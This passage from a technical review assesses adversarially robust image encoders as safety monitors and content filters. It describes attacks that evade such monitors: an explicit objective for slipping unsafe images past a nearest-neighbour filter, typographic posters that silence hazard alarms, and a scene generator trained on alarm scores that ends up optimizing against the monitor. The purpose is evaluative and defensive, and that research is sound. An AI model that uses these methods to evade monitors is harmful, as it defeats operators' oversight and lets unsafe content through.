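An encoder with a low zero-shot score may still have the information needed to classify images. Fine-tuning may have moved the satellite images away from the matching text embeddings while keeping forests apart from rivers. A monitor that compares images with stored descriptions would then fail, but a cluster map or a nearest-neighbour monitor could still work. To check, the operator can label a few hundred images and see whether images of the same kind still have similar embeddings.

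### What sets the price

All of these encoders were fine-tuned on ImageNet, and their accuracy losses are consistent with that. TeCoA² improved on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2%, while its average on the other datasets fell by 13 points.

FARE⁴ loses only 2.9 points on the sketches, which show ImageNet's classes in a very different style. It loses 21.1 points on ordinary photographs of flowers, mostly of species that have no ImageNet class. This suggests that unfamiliar categories reduce accuracy more than an unfamiliar style does. If so, a monitor could cope with the artificial look of rendered rooms better than with objects or arrangements missing from the fine-tuning images. The evidence is only suggestive because Schlarmann and colleagues didn't repeat the fine-tuning on other images. A developer could run that experiment cheaply with unlabelled scenes from the generator.

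The training radius has a clearer effect. On ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP encoder with an average clean accuracy of 64.1%, FARE training lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points at radius 1/255 and by 15.5 points at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the encoder trained at 1/255 scored 2.9% and the one trained at 4/255 scored 21.9%. The larger ViT-L/14 lost less clean accuracy at the same training radius and kept more accuracy under attack.

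Training at a larger radius lowers clean accuracy more because it moves the embeddings of clean images further from CLIP's originals. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the squared distance from the original embeddings on 500 ImageNet images. For clean images, the average was 32.7 with FARE² and 47.6 with FARE⁴, which was trained at the larger radius. For images attacked at 4/255, FARE⁴ stayed closer to the original embeddings, with an average of 81.9 compared with 103.9 for FARE² and 903.8 for the original CLIP.

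The better training radius depends on the attacks the operator expects. FARE⁴ has almost 6 points lower clean accuracy than FARE². It is only 2.8 points more robust at an attack radius of 2/255, but 11.9 points more robust at 4/255. If the main threat is a generator that rearranges whole scenes, neither robustness figure measures the relevant protection, and clean accuracy may matter more.

### Why robust accuracies from different papers rarely compare

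An encoder's robust accuracy can be high just because the attack was small. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE on ViT-B/32 at radius 1/255, the encoder scored 38.0% under attack at 1/255, 20.1% at 2/255, and 2.9% at 4/255. FARE⁴ scored 32.4% at 4/255, so it is much more robust even though that score is lower than 38.0%.

Weak attacks inflate robustness figures just as badly. Schlarmann and colleagues tested OpenFlamingo with a FARE⁴ encoder on 200 images, using CIDEr, a score that measures how well a caption matches captions written by people. At radius 4/255, the score was 55.6 under an older single attack and 21.7 under their own combination of attacks. The combination took 40 minutes instead of about five hours because it ran quick attacks first and used slower ones only on the images that had withstood them.

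These differences make much of the recent literature hard to combine. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its defense with ten-step PGD at 4/255, a much weaker search than two 100-step attacks. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses AutoAttack in its main illustration, but at a radius of 1/255. Neither result is directly comparable to the 2024 figures. A fair comparison needs the same encoder size, datasets, image resolution, attack and radius.

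Jiang and colleagues warn that fine-tuning CLIP's weights can reduce its ability to generalize, so their method, DOC, leaves the weights alone and alters each incoming image instead. It builds on the test-time counterattack of Xing and colleagues, which tries to undo an attack by searching for a small perturbation that moves the image's embedding as far as possible from where it started. DOC adds random movement at right angles to the gradient so that the search explores more directions. It also embeds several noisy copies of the image and uses the change in their embeddings to set the counterattack's strength.

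A proper test of such a defense needs an attacker who takes the counterattack into account. Jiang and colleagues note that existing test-time defenses remain vulnerable to attacks designed to get around them. Such an attack on an embedding monitor needs no special expertise. If a developer rewards a generator for a low alarm score, that score already includes the effect of the counterattack, so training optimizes the generator against the whole defended monitor.

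### Does large-scale training remove the trade-off?

FARE and TeCoA start from a pretrained CLIP model and add a short round of adversarial training. A more compute-intensive approach trains adversarially from the start, on image–caption pairs collected from the web. Malik, Naseer and Khan compared the two approaches in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026). They connected each encoder to LLaVA and tested it on image captioning and questions about images. They also retrained FARE and its label-free successor, Sim-CLIP, at 336-pixel resolution to match the CLIP encoder in their tests.

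The table shows average CIDEr scores for captions and average accuracy in percent for questions. The attack is a strong combination of methods, run on 500 images per dataset at radius 8/255, twice the training radius of FARE⁴.

| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
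| Sim-CLIP⁴ | short, on ImageNet | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| FARE⁴ | short, on ImageNet | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXL-G | web scale, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | web scale only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder in the table. It loses 4.2 points on clean captions, a third of FARE⁴'s loss, and scores three times as high as FARE⁴ under attack. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H averages 100.0 on clean captions, practically matching CLIP. That average alone would suggest that the trade-off between robustness and clean performance is gone.

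AdvXLCLIP-H is a bigger encoder than the CLIP model it matches, and it learned from different data, so its larger size or better data could be making up for a real loss from adversarial training. A proper test would compare it with an encoder of the same size, trained on the same images and captions but without attacks. Malik and colleagues' comparison includes no such encoder.

The trade-off also reappeared when Malik and colleagues took LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L and added adversarial training of the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder. Under attack, the caption score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, the caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and question-answering accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. They say only that large-scale training helps to alleviate the trade-off.

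It is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to an embedding monitor. LLaVA's language model can adapt to a new encoder during training, but a monitor with stored text embeddings can't. Malik and colleagues describe FARE and Sim-CLIP as plug-and-play baselines, which developers swap into a finished system. If the language model could not adapt to those two, part of the large encoders' lead comes from adaptation rather than from the encoders themselves.

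An operator could make up for some of this by training a linear map W that converts a robust encoder's embeddings into CLIP's. Malik and colleagues trained such maps to minimize

1 − cos(φ_c(x), W φ_r(x))

where φ_c is CLIP's image encoder and φ_r is the robust one. With the map in place, an operator can compare the robust encoder's output with ordinary CLIP text embeddings. The encoders with web-scale training retained much more zero-shot accuracy under attack than encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone. But this test used ten-step PGD at radius 1/255, so it doesn't show how they would compare with FARE⁴ in the 2024 evaluation.

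Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on images together with text is crucial, and that scale without text is not enough. Their evidence for the second claim is weak because the image-only encoder they tested in LLaVA, a ViT-B/16, was also smaller than the others and trained only on ImageNet. It scored just 54.3 on clean captions, but a large image-only encoder might have done much better.

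Their results more strongly support the idea that narrow fine-tuning data reduces coverage. AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H both went through web-scale adversarial training, but only AdvXL-H had a final stage on ImageNet. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, AdvXL-H scored 21.0% on clean images and AdvXLCLIP-H scored 42.3%. Training on ImageNet's labels does little to make an encoder preserve information about writing. A monitor that has to notice a warning label on a bottle would do much worse with AdvXL-H.

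The largest gap in the evidence is in the kinds of images tested. Most of Malik and colleagues' images are everyday photographs, on which FARE already loses the least accuracy. Their main results include no clean accuracies for satellite images, flower species or aircraft. Scale has greatly reduced the accuracy lost to robustness on everyday photographs, but whether it also restores the coverage that FARE⁴ loses on other images remains open.

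### Judging robustness by more than accuracy

Zero-shot accuracy depends only on which class scores highest. A monitor with an alarm threshold also depends on how high the score is. If fine-tuning lowered the similarity between every image and every text by 0.1, accuracy would stay the same, but the monitor would miss many hazards it used to catch.

Lu and colleagues try to preserve this absolute level during adversarial fine-tuning. For each class k, their method, UCAT, turns the cosine similarity into an amount of evidence:

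α_k = exp( (cos_k + 1) / 0.07 )

It then sums the evidence for all C classes to get α₀, and estimates the uncertainty due to lack of evidence as C / (α₀ + C). In the example above, lowering every similarity by 0.1 would leave the class probabilities unchanged but cut the total evidence to about 24% of its former value. UCAT trains the encoder to keep the relative scores and the total evidence stable under attack.

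The original CLIP often becomes more confident when an attack makes it wrong. This is a problem for operators who let a monitor decide the clear cases and send uncertain ones to human reviewers, because an attacked image may look like a clear case and go unreviewed. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this failure, so evaluations should also report how scores and confidence change under attack.

In November 2026, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, proposed a robustness measure that requires no attack. Their starting point is the idea that a robust model tends to be sensitive to the parts of an image where there is visible structure, such as the outline of a stove, while a fragile model is often sensitive to scattered pixels. Their measure, structural gradient alignment (SGA), works as follows:

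1. Compute the gradient of the model's loss for each pixel of an image. No label is necessary, because the model's own answer can serve as the target.
2. Keep only the sign of the gradient at each point, so that models with large and small gradients become comparable.
3. Find the edges in the image and the edges in this map of signs.
4. Measure how well the two sets of edges overlap, and average the result over several images.

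One way to measure the overlap is the Dice score, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), where A and B are the two sets of edge pixels. If the image has 100 edge pixels, the map has 80, and they share 45, the score is 90/180 = 0.5.

SGA ranked 14 image classifiers in about 18 seconds using ten unlabelled images per model, whereas AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on 1,000 images for a single model. An operator could use SGA to choose which of many candidate encoders to test with a full attack.

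Wang and colleagues validated SGA only by checking whether it ranked models in the same order as attacks did. Across 38 systems, the two rankings agreed on about 84% of pairs. For the seven vision-language models, which are closest to the encoders in a monitor, agreement was 80% with photographs of faces and 77% with photographs of places. SGA also worked less well on plain vision transformers, the design of CLIP's ViT encoders, because their gradients tend to break up into patches. SGA is therefore useful for screening models, but those that score high still need to be tested with attacks.

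A 50-step PGD attack at 8/255 ranked TeCoA⁴ as the most robust of the seven models, but SGA most often ranked it fifth. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two methods may capture different aspects of robustness. The choice of test images may also have contributed to the difference. Their PGD ranking used only images from an ImageNet-based dataset that all seven models classified correctly before the attack. TeCoA⁴ was trained on ImageNet's labels, and this selection removed every image that it no longer recognized after this training. In the 2024 evaluation at 4/255, TeCoA⁴ beat FARE⁴ by 44.3% to 33.3% on ImageNet but had no lead on the other 13 datasets.

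## Robust encoders as content detectors

Zero-shot tests compare images with class names, but many monitors compare images with other images. Croce and colleagues tested robust encoders on this second kind of comparison. Robust training made the encoders better at judging which images look alike, even without an attack. A filter with a robust encoder also caught most unsafe images under an attack that defeated ordinary encoders.

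The team fine-tuned several CLIP encoders with FARE and TeCoA at a radius of 4/255. They fine-tuned DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, only with FARE, because TeCoA requires a text encoder and DINO has none. Their main CLIP encoder was ConvNeXt-B, which processes images with convolutions (small filters that slide across the image) instead of a transformer.

### Choosing the closer of two images

Each item in the similarity test has a reference image and two candidates, and people have already judged which candidate is closer to the reference. The encoder embeds all three images and picks the candidate with the higher cosine similarity to the reference. Its score is the percentage of items where its pick matches the human judgment, so guessing scores 50%.

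The team used two datasets of such judgments. NIGHTS contains high-resolution synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, perspective, colour, shape and the number of objects. BAPPS contains 64-by-64-pixel patches of real photographs with distortions such as blur. The attack perturbs only the reference image, which changes both similarities at once. The table gives accuracy in percent, with attacks at radius 4/255.

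| Encoder | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ConvNeXt-B) | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| DINO | 90.2 | 1.1 | 71.5 | 0.1 |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 23.7 |

Robust training raised clean accuracy on both datasets for every encoder in the study, although such training usually lowers it. The gain is specific to the task. For the FARE encoder that gained 3.4 points on NIGHTS, average zero-shot classification accuracy over 13 datasets fell from 71.6% to 60.2%.

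The robustness on NIGHTS doesn't seem to come from a weak attack. Raising the number of search steps from 100 to 1,000 left the FARE encoder's accuracy at 74.3%. A gradient-free attack with 5,000 tries per image caused no further errors.

Croce and colleagues suggest that training against imperceptible perturbations makes an encoder rely on features that such perturbations can't easily change and that are more closely tied to meaning. They point to earlier findings that robust classifiers, like people, rely more on shape and less on texture. Their experiment with the grey image, which turned into a recognizable picture only with a robust encoder, also fits this explanation. But it is still a hypothesis, and they leave the difference between similarity and classification for future work.

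Another possible reason is that both images pass through the same fine-tuned encoder. If training shifts all embeddings in a similar way, images stay close to each other even as they move away from the matching text. This explanation must be incomplete, because the FARE encoder got worse at finding other photographs of the same landmark. Its mean average precision, which measures how highly it ranks the right photographs, fell from 44.7 to 42.2 for Oxford and from 74.6 to 64.1 for Paris. Telling one Paris monument from another probably requires detail that robust training removes.

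### Why BAPPS is harder to defend

Under attack, the FARE encoder scores 19.0% on BAPPS. Random guessing between the two candidates would score 50% however strong the attack, so the encoder picks the wrong one far more often than chance.

The likely cause is that both candidates are distorted versions of the same patch, so their similarities to the reference are nearly equal and a small shift in the embedding reverses the order. Results by distortion type support this explanation. With FARE on ViT-B/32, distortions produced by neural networks were the easiest to judge, with 86.7% accuracy on clean images and 36.1% under attack. For frame interpolation, which fills in missing video frames, the figures were 67.3% and 7.0%.

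Many household hazards resemble BAPPS in this respect. An image of a kitchen with a curtain touching a burner is almost identical to one of the same kitchen with the curtain tied back. A robust encoder may reliably distinguish a kitchen from a bedroom, even under attack, and still fail to distinguish these two images.

### The unsafe-image filter

The filter is the nearest-neighbour monitor, which uses 1,500 reference images to label each new image safe, unsafe or doubtful. Croce and colleagues tested it with sexually explicit images as the unsafe class. The attacker knows the encoder but not the reference images. This assumption is realistic because operators often use public encoders and keep their labelled images private.

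To get an unsafe image past the filter, the attacker collects a set Y of 16 safe images from elsewhere and solves

minimize over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255: Σ over y in Y of ‖ u(x + δ) − u(y) ‖²

where u is the image's embedding scaled to length 1. This raises the average cosine similarity between the perturbed image and the 16 safe ones, in the hope that its nearest neighbour in the hidden pool will be safe too. The search runs for 200 steps, and the radius is twice the one used in training. The table gives the share of images that received the correct label, in percent.

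| Encoder | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, clean | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ConvNeXt-B) | 91.6 | 4.2 | 89.4 | 1.0 |
| DreamSim | 95.6 | 5.4 | 88.6 | 0.8 |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2 | 75.0 | 88.6 | 50.6 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 46.6 |
| DINO with FARE | 84.4 | 67.1 | 80.2 | 54.6 |

The FARE encoder labels clean images about as well as ordinary CLIP does and still catches three quarters of the unsafe images under attack. It labels another 6.4% as doubtful, so an operator who has people check doubtful images would stop about 81% of the attacked unsafe images.

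DreamSim combines the embeddings of three ordinary encoders, two versions of CLIP and one DINO, which its developers fine-tuned on NIGHTS. It has the highest clean detection rate in the table but detects only 5.4% of unsafe images under attack. One perturbation can mislead all three encoders at once, so combining them did not remove the need to make them robust.

A good similarity score doesn't guarantee a good filter. TeCoA beat FARE on NIGHTS but missed far more clean unsafe images. With ViT-B/16, TeCoA again did better on NIGHTS, but it caught 32.2% of clean unsafe images while FARE caught 94.8%. Training on ImageNet labels probably damaged TeCoA's embeddings of content unlike ImageNet. Fine-tuning the FARE encoder on NIGHTS itself raised its clean accuracy on NIGHTS from 90.6% to 95.3%, but lowered its detection of clean unsafe images from 92.2% to 85.0%.

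A further experiment used photographs of guns as the unsafe class. The FARE encoder caught 98.0% of the unaltered photographs and 92.4% of those attacked at 8/255, while ordinary CLIP caught 99.1% and 9.9%. The 92.4% probably overstates how well a filter would do on new photographs, because the test photographs came from ImageNet's training set, which the team also used for adversarial fine-tuning.

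### Adding a robust encoder to an existing detector

LAION, the organization behind several large open image datasets, used its own detector to remove 176 million images, about 3%, from the LAION-5B dataset. That detector is the small classifier on CLIP embeddings that missed most unsafe images under the grey-box attack. Its developers trained it on 240,000 labelled images, more than 100 times as many as the robust filter uses.

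Croce and colleagues combined the two by rejecting an image if either one flags it. They dropped the doubtful class for this comparison, so the nearest-neighbour figures differ from those in the previous table.

| Detector | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, clean | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 99.6 | 28.2 | 98.2 | 13.1 |
| Nearest neighbour, CLIP | 99.4 | 4.2 | 95.4 | 0.0 |
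| Nearest neighbour, FARE | 98.4 | 82.8 | 92.2 | 56.4 |
| LAION detector + FARE | 99.8 | 91.0 | 89.6 | 9.3 |

The combination raises detection under attack from 28.2% to 91.0%. The team attacked each detector separately, with its own perturbation, and counted an unsafe image as missed only if both attacks succeeded. A real image can carry only one perturbation, and one that fools both detectors is harder to find, so 91.0% is a cautious estimate for this type of attack.

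However, the combination wrongly rejects 10.4% of clean safe images, compared with 1.8% for the LAION detector alone. In a set of a million images, 3% of them unsafe, the LAION detector would discard about 17,500 safe images and the combination about 101,000. If every unsafe image were perturbed, the LAION detector would let through about 21,500 of them and the combination about 2,700. Croce and colleagues think the loss of safe images is likely acceptable for a dataset as widely used as LAION's.

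Operators have more reason to be cautious when they use the alarm rate to estimate how many scenes are flawed. At these error rates, a batch of 1,000 scenes with 100 flawed ones would trigger about 193 alarms. Operators would first have to correct for the false alarms using a labelled sample.

The 91.0% also depends on what the attacker knows. Under the white-box attack, the LAION detector mislabelled every image, both safe and unsafe. The combination's only guaranteed protection would then come from the robust nearest-neighbour filter, which is 82.8% accurate if its reference images stay secret. The white-box test did not cover this filter. An attacker who knew the reference images could target the closest safe one instead of 16 stand-ins, so the filter's accuracy would probably fall below 82.8%.

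### Attacks that cause false alarms

Under attack, the combination clears only 9.3% of safe images, fewer than the LAION detector does alone. Rejecting an image when either detector flags it helps catch unsafe images, but it also lets an attacker get a safe image rejected by fooling only the weaker detector.

Some attackers want a detector to flag harmless content, either to get a competitor's pictures removed from a dataset or to overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms until the operator loosens the threshold. A generator rewarded for raising few alarms gains no reward from doing this. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) study such attacks on multimodal guardrails, which are models that screen combinations of images and text.

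The nearest-neighbour filter with FARE clears 56.4% of attacked safe images on its own, more than the combination does. An operator who cares equally about both kinds of error might therefore prefer the filter alone, even though it catches fewer attacked unsafe images.

### Filters in current use

Dataset builders already accept many false alarms to reduce misses. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset of captioned images, uses three detectors for unsafe content, with deliberately strict thresholds. Many of the rejected images are only mildly unsafe, and some are harmless pictures of sculptures and paintings. Using several detectors helps when they make different mistakes on ordinary images, but DreamSim's result is a reason not to rely on this under attack.

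Larger guard models have the same weakness. In 2024, Meta tested Llama Guard Vision, a language model it had fine-tuned to classify images and text as safe or harmful. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, PGD at radius 8/255 raised the share of harmful content the model misclassified from 21% to 70%. Meta recommended adversarial training before deployment.

A filter that also screens captions needs a robust text encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) introduced one called LEAF and measured its accuracy at increasing values of k, the attacker's budget for changing the text. At k = 4 and above, the original CLIP and FARE models were almost never right. LEAF did best at every k, although it was trained only with k = 1. Only models with robust encoders for both images and text withstood attacks on both.

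### Similarity metrics with a certificate

A certificate proves that no attack within a given radius can change the result, which a robustness figure from a particular attack cannot do. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) built what they describe as the first similarity metric with such a guarantee.

LipSim uses a 1-Lipschitz encoder, which means that the embedding can never move further than the image does:

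‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

The measure ‖δ‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector. One squares the change in every pixel value, adds up the squares and takes the root, with black as 0 and white as 1. The guarantee comes from the design of the network's layers, not from training against attacks. The embeddings also have length 1, so the cosine similarity to another image y is the dot product f(x) · f(y), and a perturbation changes it by

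(f(x + δ) − f(x)) · f(y) ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ · 1 ≤ ‖δ‖₂

If a scene has similarity 0.96 to a reference image of a hazard and the alarm threshold is 0.8, no perturbation shorter than 0.16 can silence the alarm.

When choosing which of two candidate images is closer to a reference image, the certified radius is the gap between the two similarities divided by ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂, the distance between the candidates' embeddings. With a gap of 0.1 and a distance of 0.5, no perturbation of the reference image up to length 0.2 can change the choice. Computing the radius takes little more work than making the comparison.

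These radii are very small for images. Changing all 150,528 values of a full-size image by one brightness level gives a perturbation of length 388/255. The largest radius for which Ghazanfari and colleagues report certified accuracy is 108/255, or about a quarter of one brightness level per value if spread evenly. The 8/255 attack on the unsafe-image filter can produce a perturbation 29 times as long as that radius.

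The guarantee also lowers accuracy. DreamSim, whose embeddings LipSim learned to imitate, scores 96.2% on NIGHTS without an attack, while the version of LipSim with the strongest certificates scores 82.9%. LipSim can certify a correct choice for 66.4% of comparisons at radius 36/255, but only 23.5% at 108/255. Training with a smaller safety margin raised clean accuracy to 85.6% but lowered the share certified at 108/255 to 11.2%.

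A choice without a certificate may still be hard to change. The version with the smaller margin kept 82.9% accuracy under an actual attack at radius 0.5 (slightly larger than 108/255). Its true robustness at that radius is between the certified figure and the attack result.

LipSim does poorly as a content filter. In tests by Croce and colleagues, the high-margin version detected 65.8% of unsafe images without an attack and 26.2% under attack at 8/255, compared with 92.2% and 75.0% for the FARE encoder. Croce and colleagues suggest that LipSim's simpler architecture explains its low clean accuracy. The results under attack are consistent with LipSim's robustness certificate, because the attack is far outside the certified radius.

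### Certificates for ordinary encoders

Smoothing guarantees that a small perturbation changes an image's embedding only slightly, and it doesn't require replacing the encoder. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to many copies of an image, embeds each copy and averages the embeddings. The average changes little because the noisy copies of the original image and of the perturbed one largely overlap.

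Let c be the average cosine similarity between the noisy copies' embeddings and the clean one, and let S = (1 + c) / 2. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the perturbation has length at most ε, the smoothed embedding of the perturbed image keeps a cosine similarity to the original clean embedding of at least

2 Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The theorem applies when Φ⁻¹(S) is larger than ε/σ. With c = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the guaranteed similarity is about 0.75.

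Ordinary encoders perform poorly on noisy images, so Xia and colleagues added a small network that removes noise from the image and another that corrects the embedding. With σ = 0.5, this raised CLIP's average certified radius from 0.101 to 0.455, where a certificate guarantees a similarity above 0.5. They trained and tested these networks on the same 50 ImageNet classes, so the result provides little evidence about coverage of other content. Estimating c also took 10,000 noisy copies per image, which would require a lot of computation for a monitor that screens every output of a generator.

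A guaranteed similarity of 0.5 to the clean embedding is also too weak for most alarm thresholds. Xia and colleagues show that if an image has similarity a to a stored description and the guarantee is γ, the score under attack can drop to

γa − √( (1 − γ²)(1 − a²) )

For the kitchen scene with a = 0.96, a guarantee of 0.5 allows the score to fall to 0.24. The guarantee would have to be about 0.94 to keep the score above the threshold of 0.8.

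In attack tests at radius 8, far larger than any certified radius, the similarity of smoothed CLIP embeddings stayed above 0.5 for 79.8% of images under PGD, but for only 5.4% under a version of PGD that adjusts its step size.

The nearest-neighbour filter needs a different kind of guarantee, because its decision depends on distances to stored images. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, November 2026) proves a rule for classifiers that label an image by its nearest stored example. If the label stays the same for any shift of the image's embedding up to r, and the encoder stretches distances near that image by at most a factor of L, then no perturbation of the image smaller than r/L can change the label. For example, if r = 0.2 and L = 10, no perturbation smaller than 0.02 can change it.

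L. Khan and colleagues train the encoder on noisy copies of images and penalize it whenever it stretches a distance too far. This takes less compute than adversarial training, but it checks only the copies drawn during training, so they call the robustness empirical, not certified. On handwritten digits, their model kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at radius 0.20, where nearly all models without the penalty failed. Their other tests used small sets of photographs.

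They also describe an earlier classifier by Voráček and Hein with a true certificate, whose radius limits a perceptual distance (computed from a neural network's features) instead of the change in pixel values. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, it reached 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy. A perceptual radius comes closer to what a person would consider a small change, but the certificate still covers only attacks that stay near an original picture.

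## Why robustness to small perturbations does not stop changes of content

Robust training and certificates protect an encoder only against small changes to an existing image. A world generator produces each scene from scratch, so this protection does not cover most of what it can produce.

### The argument in three premises

1. Robust training makes an encoder give similar embeddings to a reference image and to any image within a radius ε of it.
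2. A world generator has no reference image and no requirement to stay near one.
3. Similar embeddings for two images do not make either embedding correct.

Robust training therefore doesn't guarantee that a monitor will judge the generator's scenes correctly. The third premise addresses the objection that every scene could serve as its own reference image. Even if an encoder is stable around every scene, that stability preserves wrong scores as well as right ones. For example, if the monitor gives a hazardous kitchen a similarity of 0.5, below the alarm threshold of 0.8, then every slightly altered copy of that kitchen also scores about 0.5 and raises no alarm.

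A change in brightness can fall far outside the training radius of FARE⁴ (4/255) without changing what an image shows. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, raising every pixel value by 0.1 is a change of 25.5/255, or about 6.4 times that radius. The kitchen looks as if someone had switched on a second lamp, but the papers still lie beside the lit stove.

Robustness to small perturbations does not guarantee robustness to changes of content. But CLIP was trained on photographs taken in many kinds of light, so the encoder may still handle the addition of a second lamp well. Only experiments can show how a particular change affects it.

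### Adversarial examples without a reference image

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, gave the formal definition. Let O be the set of images that people can label, o(x) the label people give to image x, f(x) the classifier's label, and T a set of test images. The familiar kind of adversarial example, based on perturbation, belongs to the set

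A_p = { x in O : some x′ in T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

An unrestricted adversarial example only has to belong to

A_u = { x in O : f(x) ≠ o(x) }

The definition of A_u uses no reference image x′ and so no radius. A_u contains every member of A_p and is far larger. For the household monitor, o(x) is what a careful inspector would conclude and f(x) is whether the alarm goes off. Unrestricted evasion is the part of A_u where the inspector would find a hazard but the alarm does not go off.

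Song and colleagues limited O to realistic images. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) extends it to any image with a recognizable class. The broader definition suits a world generator better, because a robot can learn from a kitchen that looks artificial.

Testing takes more human work without a reference image, because a person has to look at each new image to label it. A tester who changes a labelled photograph by only a few brightness levels can keep the old label. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that used human judges, in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. An attack would succeed only if all the judges agreed on what the image showed and the model confidently gave the other answer. Models could abstain on any number of attack images, but they had to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary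 images correctly.

A similar test would suit the household monitor. It would use only scenes that all the inspectors call hazardous, excluding borderline cases such as a curtain half a metre from the burner. It would count a miss whenever the monitor neither raised the alarm nor referred the scene to a person.

Certified robustness to small perturbations does not protect against changes of content, as Song and colleagues showed with handwritten digits. The stronger of the two certified classifiers they tested was provably robust within radius 0.1 on 94.2% of the test images. For each digit, they used a generator to produce 1,000 new images that this classifier got wrong, and five people labelled each image. For 88.8% of the images, the majority chose the digit that the generator was supposed to produce. The team stressed that this did not break the certificate, which covered only images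 close to the test set.

### Light, colour and viewpoint

The mildest changes of content alter how a scene looks but not what is in it. In the kitchen, the generator could turn the camera a few degrees, make the light warmer, or add steam from a pan. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) made changes like these with an image generator, such as adding fog to a picture of a castle. Its experiments used ordinary CLIP encoders, so they don't show whether robust encoders would do better.

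Older experiments on classifiers suggest that protection against one type of change carries over poorly to others. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained a network to resist norm-bounded perturbations of the kind FARE uses. Its accuracy was 55.7% against those perturbations, but only 4.6% against an attack that bent the image slightly and 37.5% against one that shifted its colours.

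An operator can do more about evasion through lighting or camera angle than about the other types. If the monitor renders every scene itself, from fixed viewpoints and under fixed lamps, the generator no longer controls either, though it still controls everything else in the room.

### Writing and dominant objects

Writing inside a picture can mislead CLIP, in what researchers call a typographic attack. For example, a photograph of a cat with the word "dog" on it may get an embedding close to "a photo of a dog". CLIP learned from captions, and *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes this weakness to that reliance on text.

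The two-entry embeddings from the kitchen example show how this could silence an alarm. The kitchen is at (3, 4), the hazard phrase at (4, 3), and "an empty hallway" at (4, −3). Suppose a poster reading "empty hallway" hangs above the stove and shifts the picture's embedding towards that phrase. If the poster and the rest of the scene count equally, the embedding becomes (7, 1). Its similarity to the hazard phrase is 0.88, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so the alarm still goes off. If the poster counts double, the embedding becomes (11, −2), the similarity drops to 0.68, and the alarm stays silent. A large aquarium or a Christmas tree could have the same effect without any words.

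FARE doesn't correct any undue weight that CLIP gives to writing in an image, such as the text on a poster. It trains the new encoder to reproduce the original CLIP embedding of every clean image, and a picture with a poster in it counts as clean.

Robust encoders may even do worse than ordinary ones when an image contains misleading text. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models, including four FARE and two TeCoA encoders, on images without the usual adversarial perturbations. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 pictures of objects with misleading words on them, the robust encoders classified 31.6% correctly, fewer than ordinary CLIP did. This doesn't prove that robust training makes encoders more susceptible to misleading text, because robust encoders also recognize fewer images that contain no text. The paper points out that the models have comparable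 accuracy on ImageNet, but FARE and TeCoA train on ImageNet, so a general loss of accuracy would be hardest to see there. Testing the models on photographs of the same objects with and without the words would settle the question.

Several recent defenses find the parts of CLIP that respond to writing and suppress them. *Dyslexify* does this without further training. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu et al. (2026) aim to make the search for those parts more efficient. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026) tested another version on RTA-100 and on two small sets of everyday objects with sticky notes, containing 171 and 110 images. A household monitor whose encoder disregards writing can't read the warning label on a bottle of bleach, and these defenses do nothing about the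 aquarium.

### New arrangements

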